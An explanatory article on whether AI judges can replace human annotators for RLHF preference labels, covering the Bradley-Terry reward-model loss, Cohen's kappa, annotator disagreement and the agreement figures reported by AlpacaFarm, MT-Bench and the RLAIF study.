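# AI and Human Preference Annotators Compared: Agreement, Quality and Cost, 2022 to 2025

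## What is a preference label, and what would make an AI's labels as good as a person's?

A preference label is a record of which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Companies that build chat models such as ChatGPT collect these labels by the tens of thousands and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. Early on, people supplied the labels. Between 2022 and 2025, a series of studies reported that language models could supply them about as well for a fraction of the price. A human label comes from a person, and an AI label comes from a language model. An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses.

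### From one label to a trained model

A preference label is an annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt. In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale. One response explains in two sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises, and that a fridge speeds this up. The other is five times as long, opens warmly, says bread goes stale because it dries out, and adds four tips on storage. The short response explains the chemistry correctly, while the long one is only partly right but may be more useful to someone with bread to store. The annotator reads both and picks the short one.

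A preference label carries very little information. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, the chosen response is better than the alternative but often not correct in any absolute sense. Some interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice between the two responses before training on it.

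*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and the standard pipeline follows that method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those examples. A model that has had this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no training on preferences is called the SFT baseline.

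Next the contractors compared responses. To save time each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt in one sitting, and the team split every ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. On these pairs the team trained a reward model: a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. Training a reward model means minimising the pairwise loss:

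loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Applying σ to the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's gives the estimated probability that an annotator would make this choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores the short bread answer at 1.2 and the long one at 0.2, and the annotator picks the short one, the difference of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had picked the long answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31. Each training step adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

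The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

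The loss also determines how the reward model handles disagreement among annotators. If 100 people judge the bread pair and 70 pick the short answer, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives that answer a 70% chance of being preferred, a score difference of about 0.85. The 30 dissenting labels narrow the gap but do not reverse it. Given enough labels, noise, meaning error that varies from label to label, averages out in this way, but bias, meaning error that repeats in the same direction, does not. If most annotators mistake length for quality, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and more labels from the same annotators will only make it do so more reliably.

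In the last step developers train the policy, which is the model that will eventually answer users and which starts as a copy of the SFT baseline. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This step needs prompts but no further labels. The quantity to maximise is roughly

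average score − β × (distance from the SFT baseline)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over text have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without it the policy can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the policy to the labelled pairs directly, most often with a method named direct preference optimization (DPO), but they still need the labels.

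### How a language model produces a label

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotators in RLHF with an AI judge and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The term comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers used a mixture of human and AI labels in 2022. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, described a complete RLAIF procedure and compared the result directly with RLHF. The judge was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model with no special training in judging.

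The judge's prompt opens with instructions, which can be short or detailed. For summaries, the short version describes the model as an expert rater and instructs it to output 1 or 2. The detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a handout for human annotators would. The prompt may then include a few solved examples. The text and the two responses follow, numbered 1 and 2, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token (a word or piece of a word) is the verdict.

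A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers used the probabilities of "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one, rather than a written verdict. In the bread example, the judge might put 63% on "1", 27% on "2" and the rest on other tokens, which rescales to 70% and 30%. The rescaled probabilities distinguish a judge that leans one way from one that is nearly certain, which a bare "1" would not.

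Asking the model to reason first is optional and takes an extra pass. The researchers replaced the prompt's final line with a request to explain which response is better. They then pasted the model's explanation after the original prompt, restored the usual ending and read the two probabilities as before.

The order of the responses also affects the judge's answer. When Lee and colleagues showed the judge the same summaries in both orders, the largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, almost always the first. The smallest version did so for 56% of pairs, almost always picking the second. They therefore queried every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose the short answer about bread gets 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the label narrowly favours the short answer,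 whereas a single query would have favoured the short answer in one order and the long answer in the other. Swapping the order addresses only the effect of position. It would not remove a bias towards long answers, because the long answer is just as long in both orders.

The result is a soft label, here 55 to 45. The reward model can train on it directly, using a loss of 0.55 times the pairwise loss for choosing the short answer plus 0.45 times the pairwise loss for choosing the long one. To compare the judge with people, the researchers rounded the soft label to a single choice.

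Developers now more commonly let the judge explain its reasoning and then state a choice in text, according to the full version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). With a widely used prompt of this type, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge gives a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie.

### Agreement, with and without chance

The agreement rate between two annotators is the share of items to which they give the same label. Between people it measures inter-annotator agreement, and between an AI judge and a person it is the figure that studies most often report as the judge's accuracy. An agreement rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because two annotators who chose between two labels by flipping coins would agree about half the time. The amount of agreement expected by chance depends on how often each annotator uses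 each label.

Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything lower. Chance agreement is the product of the rates at which the two annotators pick the first response, plus the same product for the second response. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and agree on 80 of them.

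| | Each picks the first response 50% of the time | Each picks the first response 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the first response | 40 | 80 |
| Both pick the second response | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

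The agreement rate is the same in both columns. In the right-hand column, however, the two annotators never both picked the second response. They agreed only because both nearly always picked the first, and they would be expected to agree slightly more often if each had chosen at random while picking the first response just as often.

Lopsided labels of this kind occur in practice. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of AI research systems, three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of the items they checked, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything correct. The study also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.853 for the same labels, which in effect fixes chance agreement at 50%, and I would not call either kappa wrong.

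 When one label is nearly universal, there are too few cases of the other to show whether the annotators can recognise it.

This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels if researchers shuffle the order of the responses. If either annotator picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50% whatever the other does, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 75% then means a kappa of 0.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with an agreement rate of 80% and a kappa of 0.59, almost the same as the values in the left-hand column of the table.

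The shortcut fails when annotators can declare ties or when one label dominates. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 AI judges, reports that the best judge matched the reference labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench items but had a kappa of only 0.511. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, so one label was probably far more common than the others. The paper attributes the gap between the figures to a balanced mix of A, B and tie, but that cannot be right, because such a mix would put chance agreement near 33%.

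Some studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6 for the table's left-hand column and 1 − 0.20/0.18 ≈ −0.11 for the right-hand one, the same as kappa apart from a small correction for sample size. Alpha is useful when there are more than two annotators, when some of them skipped items, or when the labels are points on a scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha, like kappa, does not separate systematic bias from random error.

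Medical statisticians also distinguish reliability, which is agreement with another rater, from validity, which is agreement with a gold standard (*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*). Preference labelling seldom has a gold standard. A human label on the bread question is one person's opinion, and an AI judge that disagrees with it may be wrong or may know more about the subject than that person does.

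### Three meanings of "as good as a human"

The claim that AI labels are as good as human ones can mean that the two sets of labels match. Researchers test this by asking an AI to label pairs that people have already labelled and computing the agreement rate. The test is cheap and needs no training run, which helps explain its popularity.

An AI's labels can also be as good as a person's in the sense that a reward model trained on them predicts human choices as well as one trained on human labels. The test is pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs held out of training in which the reward model gives the human's choice the higher score. In a strict version of this test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their human contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the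 time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels they had trained on.

An AI's labels can also be as good as a person's in the sense that people like the final policy as much. To measure this, evaluators compare responses from two policies, regardless of how the labels were produced. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer one policy's responses to the other's. Lee and colleagues collected all three measurements and found that RLAIF's win rate was about the same as RLHF's or higher.

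A user of the finished model cares about the policy, but the other two tests are easier to run, and success on one does not guarantee success on the next. The reward model depends on the kind of error in the labels as well as the amount. Two sets of labels can each match human labels 75% of the time, but if one set's errors are random and the other's all favour longer answers, they will train quite different reward models despite having the same agreement rate. The agreement rate can also understate how useful the labels are, because a reward model that averages over many noisy labels may predict people's choices better than any single label does.

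An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy changes during training. Pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, usually from the SFT baseline or a similar model. As training proceeds, the policy's responses become less like that set and shift towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses it overrates. A flaw that affects one test pair in a hundred can end up in a large share of the policy's answers. In a harmless case reported by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on either human or AI labels often added stray full stops or spaces to the ends of summaries, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to evaluators. The match between reward model and policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy that started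 from a different base model than their own.

A high win rate for the trained model doesn't show that the labels were good either. The evaluators who compare the final answers are also annotators. If they and the annotators who labelled the training pairs both favour long, friendly answers, a model can win with a long but poor explanation of why bread goes stale.

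## How often did human annotators agree with one another?

In the studies that set the standard for RLHF, people who compared the same two responses picked the same one between 63% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any claim that an AI judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other depends on rates like these. Some of the rates measure agreement among annotators, while others measure agreement between annotators and the researchers who hired them.

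### Who agreed with whom

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. New annotators first took a paid training course on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered annotators' questions in a chat room and later fired the weakest performers.

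For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate annotators with a test that included flagging sensitive text and ranking responses. They favoured candidates whose labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also hired a held-out group of annotators from the same vendors. These annotators took no screening test and produced no training data.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing in conversations with the model, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement, and they mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

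| Study | People compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened, held-out contractors with one another | 77.3% |
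| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

The summary annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A real difference in that direction would be odd, and the standard errors, 2 points for the 77% and 4 points for the 73%, are wide enough for the true rates to be equal. The 77% also comes from one subset of pairs, and the team estimated 73% across the whole training set. All of the summary figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises the agreement rates because those pairs tend to be the closest.

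The InstructGPT figures provide no evidence that screening annotators for agreement with researchers makes them agree more with each other. Unscreened annotators agreed with each other more than screened annotators did, although the two groups may well have judged different pairs.

The 63% at Anthropic is best compared with the 73% and 77% for annotators and researchers at OpenAI, because it doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues called it poor, but it is based on only about 320 pairs, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. They also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The gap between the companies is still the best evidence here that training annotators helps, but it may partly reflect a difference in tasks. OpenAI's annotators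 compared short summaries of a post they had just read, while Anthropic's compared replies in open-ended conversations.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two more recent datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through Prolific labelled about 10,000 pairs, with four people labelling each pair. The organisers used education to decide who qualified. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 US-based crowdworkers from Scale AI scored single responses from 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores served as the preference. Agreement was lower for MultiPref, whose organisers checked qualifications, with a kappa of 0.268 compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and in whether people compared responses or scored them one at a time, so the comparison does not show whether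 checking qualifications affected agreement.

Neither value converts directly into an agreement rate, because this version of kappa gives more weight to large differences than to small ones. As a rough guide, 72% agreement on two-way choices corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 omits, so agreement computed from the public version will be higher.

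### Close pairs

The same people agree more on some pairs than on others. The researchers in the summary project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from the SFT baseline with one by the post's author, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single model trained with reinforcement learning.

One hard pair of summaries concerned a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. The first summary mentioned doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed, and doubts about her bridal party. The second was a single accurate sentence about crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but it missed most of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. They had to weigh accuracy against coverage, and the instructions listed such criteria in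 rough order of importance but gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another.

When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion usually doesn't resolve pure differences of taste, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed or criteria that the group had not settled. However, people also give way to colleagues, so the 95% figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

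Pairs of responses close in quality become more common as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, and they expected the best responses to become harder to pick out. An agreement rate measured on pairs from 2020 models therefore does not apply to pairs from much stronger models, even with the same annotators.

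### How much of the disagreement is noise?

If disagreement is mostly noise, adding annotators should help, because their errors will partly cancel. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that each pair has an answer most people would give, and that each annotator independently gives it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both give that answer or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

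An agreement rate of 72% corresponds to p of about 0.83. The majority of three such annotators would give the common answer about 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher as reliable as each of them about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three annotators on the pairs that had enough labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

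Annotators seem to have leaned towards one answer on most of the harder pairs, which a majority vote could then recover. If they had all agreed on the easy pairs and split evenly on the rest, a 72% agreement rate would require an even split on 56% of pairs, and a majority vote would have gained nothing. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

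Neither result shows why the minority disagreed, because the calculation counts an annotator who misread the post the same as one who prefers shorter summaries.

### Mistakes

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for mistakes in Anthropic's dataset. They counted how many of eight reward models that did well on the benchmark RewardBench scored the crowdworker's chosen response higher than the other. None did for 7.1% of the labels, and only one, two or three did for another 18.7%.

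Using AI models to measure how unreliable people are is circular. Reward models of this kind often learn from the same few datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so eight of them can share a bias and outvote a crowdworker who was right. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even the best reward models may not match true human preferences.

Yeh and colleagues also had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The more reward models supported an original label, the more often these annotators did too, so the models' support was a useful indicator of label quality. They then looked at pairs where neither the reward models nor the new annotators supported the original label, and attributed 64% of these to simple mislabelling. In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities,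 and the crowdworker chose a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Even if that 64% held for every label that no reward model supported, those errors would make up less than 5% of the dataset. There are surely mistakes elsewhere in the data, but 25% is not an error rate. When the three new annotators disagreed, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases. More often they had different thresholds for what was good enough (37%) or different criteria (29%), or the user's question was a matter of taste (28%). In the part of the dataset about harm, both responses were often bad, but the original task had forced crowdworkers to pick one.

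Researchers disagree on whether to remove suspect labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the annotators with the poorest agreement did not help. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that no reward model supported and dropped many of the pairs where both responses were bad. GPT-4o then judged the model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as the original on 77 of 100 prompts, but this measures improvement by an AI's standard, and other AI models had guided the cleaning.

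### Taste and unclear instructions

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from taste rather than error. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. These shares make disagreement look more common than it is, because a group of four annotators is more likely than a group of two to include a dissenter. Under the simple model above, with two-way agreement of 72%, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter.

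Three of the researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting came to 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which some annotators miss or forgive, to 14% and 24%. The pair of answers about stale bread would count under both length and error.

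The researchers inferred these causes from the responses, since nobody asked the annotators to explain their choices. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to name length as the reason. The researchers agreed moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Even so, carelessness seems an unlikely explanation for their examples. In one, the prompt is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. People differ in whether they want the long list of considerations.

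A reward model can average out disagreement caused by carelessness, but if it averages over differences in taste, it will favour the majority's taste for everyone. In principle, the pairwise loss should at least bring the two responses' scores closer together when annotators disagree. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even after training on every individual label.

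Vague instructions can also produce disagreement that looks like a difference in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can be consistent and still disagree with the others because they define the word differently. Better instructions could fix this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from taste.

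### Annotators who disagree with themselves

People disagree with one another partly because each person is inconsistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science label 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students labelling each pair. The students had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to judge quality. Each student labelled the same pairs twice, once by choosing a response or "none" and once by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5.

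When choosing between responses, two students gave the same answer for 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. This rate is lower than OpenAI's, but it counts a pair as a disagreement if one student stated a preference and the other answered "none". The published figures imply that both students stated a preference for about 69% of the pairs and chose the same response in about 72% of those. On that basis, the lightly trained students agreed as often as OpenAI's trained summary annotators, though on different material. Agreement was almost the same when students scored the responses, with a kappa of 0.38, so the study found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

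Each student judged pairs in both formats, and their two answers matched for only 60% of pairs. Two different students using the same format matched about as often. Tied scores account for much of the mismatch between formats, but for 12% of the pairs a student's preference reversed. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement did so in both formats. Some of that difference must be due to chance, because only two students judged each pair. Even so, whether a pair causes strong disagreement seems to depend largely on the format.

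Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases of people rating inconsistently. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated on a 100-point scale, one person saw the same routine reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. They also used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people judged how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

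Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but the results in their appendix put this at about 11%. They repeatedly drew five raters per request and compared the majority verdict from all raters with the verdict from the more consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests. It changed for another 11 when they used only the less consistent half, and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

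Even the 11% figure needs careful interpretation, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. On such requests, a new sample of five raters will reverse some verdicts regardless of who is in the pool. The figure also describes ratings of requests rather than choices between responses, so it can't be used to estimate how many preference labels would flip.

The same analysis suggests that inconsistent raters may bias the average rating as well as add noise. The more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so adding inconsistent raters would make the average more lenient. The measure of consistency is open to question, though. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who carefully separates harmless from dangerous requests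 about privacy could therefore look inconsistent.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Some labels sold as human may come partly from a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on MTurk to summarise medical abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

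Both experiments involved writing, so the rates may not carry over to preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes only a click, so a worker saves less typing by asking a chatbot. Chatbot use is also harder to detect because a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

Chatbot use probably didn't affect the early agreement rates from OpenAI and Anthropic, because the researchers collected those labels before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The annotators behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both published in 2024, could easily have consulted a chatbot, but may not have. If several annotators asked the same model about the same pair of responses, their labels would agree more often with each other, and with an AI judge, than their own opinions would.

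## How often did AI judges agree with human annotators?

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 found that AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported 65% agreement for a group of AI judges and 66% for people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported 85% for GPT-4 and 81% for people. Lee and colleagues reported 78% for PaLM 2, compared with a published range of 73 to 77% for people. Much of the 20-point spread between the AI figures comes from which pairs the researchers counted and how they handled ties.

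| Study | AI judge | People | Pairs counted | Human–human | Human–AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 simulated annotators | 16 selected crowdworkers | Forced choice, no ties | 66% | 65% |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 58 raters, mostly graduate students | Ties dropped | 81% | 85% |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | GPT-4 | The same raters | Ties counted | 63% | 66% |
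| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 Large | OpenAI's summary annotators | High-confidence pairs for the AI, a wider set for people | 73–77% | 78% |

### A panel selected for agreement

AlpacaFarm is a set of tools for testing RLHF methods cheaply, with AI judges in place of crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues built 13 judges from several OpenAI models, varying the prompt, the solved examples and the number of pairs per query. They also recruited 34 workers on MTurk, tested them on 25 comparisons, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time.

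The reference label was the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The AI judges matched it 65% of the time, and a held-out crowdworker matched it 66% of the time. One judge with a single prompt reached 68%. The comparison was fair in that the AI judges and the held-out crowdworker were measured against the same reference. However, the crowdworkers had been selected for sharing the authors' preferences, and the same authors designed the judges' prompts. A broader panel would probably have agreed less with both the AI judges and one another, so it is unclear whether the selection favoured the AI judges or the crowdworkers.

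An annotator is also more likely to agree with a majority than with one other person. Under the simple model of noisy annotators from the previous section, a person who matches the majority of three others 66% of the time would match any one of them only about 62% of the time. That is close to the 63% between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers, and well below OpenAI's 73% for summaries. A likely reason for the lower agreement is that the paired responses were similar in quality. For example, the pairs that AlpacaFarm's annotators labelled for training all came from one small model with 7 billion parameters.

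The AI labels used in most of AlpacaFarm's training runs agreed with people even less often. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of them to imitate human inconsistency, which by itself would lower an agreement rate of 65% to about 58%.

### Ties and inconsistent verdicts

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Each of the 58 human raters judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted.

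With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 66% of first answers, and two human raters agreed with each other on 63%. Random choice among the three options would give 33%. The better-known figures, 85% for GPT-4 and a rater and 81% for two raters, exclude every comparison in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent. This left 859 of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater, and 479 of 721 between raters.

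GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 886 of all 1,343 comparisons and about 730 of the 859 that remained after filtering. They therefore agreed on only about 156 of the 484 that the filter removed, or 32%. For two raters, the figure is about 27%. When one side saw a tie, the other usually preferred one of the answers. The 85% agreement rate applies to about two-thirds of the comparisons, so a developer who wants a label for every pair should expect lower agreement.

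Dropping ties raised both rates by similar amounts, so it does not explain GPT-4's small lead over people. But the lead is too small to mean much, because the 81% has a standard error of nearly 2 points even if every vote was independent. On the follow-up questions, raters agreed with one another slightly more often than with GPT-4 when ties counted (67% against 66%) and slightly less often when ties were dropped (82% against 85%). The results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with these raters about as often as they agreed with one another, but not the claim that it agreed with them more often.

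When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but it could also mean that people defer to a fluent explanation.

The effect of ties is larger in the second half of the study, which used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Three AI judges compared the same answers for a sample of about 3,000 votes. There is no human–human agreement rate because each visitor voted on their own conversation.

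| AI judge | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement with ties dropped | Comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4 leads by 10 points or more in the first column of percentages but by only 3 or 4 in the second. GPT-3.5 and Claude gave a usable verdict less often, and the filter did not lower their scores for this. With ties dropped, a judge that gave consistent verdicts on easy pairs but contradicted itself on every hard one would score very well.

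Researchers still use both measures. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalised emotional support, reports that pairs of AI judges agreed on 66 to 76% of comparisons when ties were included and 82 to 91% when they were excluded. It compares these figures with MT-Bench's human agreement rates of 63% and 81%. Those rates come from graduate students comparing 2023 models on general questions, so they are a poor guide to how often people would agree about emotional support.

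### Easy pairs

On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when they were most unequal. A study's agreement rate can therefore be high just because it compares strong models with weak ones, and MT-Bench included several such pairings.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) attributes both AI judges' disagreement with people and their inconsistency with themselves to how close the two responses are in quality. It also argues that the close pairs, which account for most of the inconsistency, often matter least for ranking models. That is a reasonable defence of using AI judges to rank models, but it applies less to preference labels for training, where the two responses often come from the same model and close pairs are common.

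Easy pairs also help explain the 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues reported for summaries. They used OpenAI's dataset, in which annotators recorded their preference and confidence on a nine-point scale, and kept only pairs scored 1, 2, 8 or 9. The human range of 73 to 77%, which they took from Stiennon and colleagues, also covered pairs on which annotators had weaker preferences. People would probably agree with one another more often on the high-confidence pairs too, as OpenAI's researchers did on easier comparisons.

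The 78% also comes from the best of 11 prompts that Lee and colleagues tried on this set. The simplest prompt reached 76.1%. Because each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, picking the best prompt afterwards probably inflates the figure only slightly, so the confidence filter is the bigger concern. They concluded only that the judge "performs well in absolute terms", which is fair.

The other two tasks used Anthropic's data, with no confidence filter. With the best prompts, the AI judge matched human labels 69.1% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Both rates are higher than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers, but that figure came from a small and possibly harder sample. The study therefore has no directly comparable human agreement rate for any of its three tasks.

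### Size and prompting

The judge's size affected agreement more than most changes to the prompt did. On summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 matched human labels 78.0% of the time, a smaller version 73.8%, and the smallest 62.7%. The smallest judge beat chance by less than half as much as the largest did. Lee and colleagues suggest this was partly because the smallest judge had a stronger preference for summaries in one position.

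Asking PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement by 1.4 points on summaries with the simple prompt, and by 1.3 points on helpfulness. With the detailed prompt, this raised agreement less on summaries and not at all on harmlessness. Solved examples helped only on harmlessness. Adding eight of them to the detailed prompt cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

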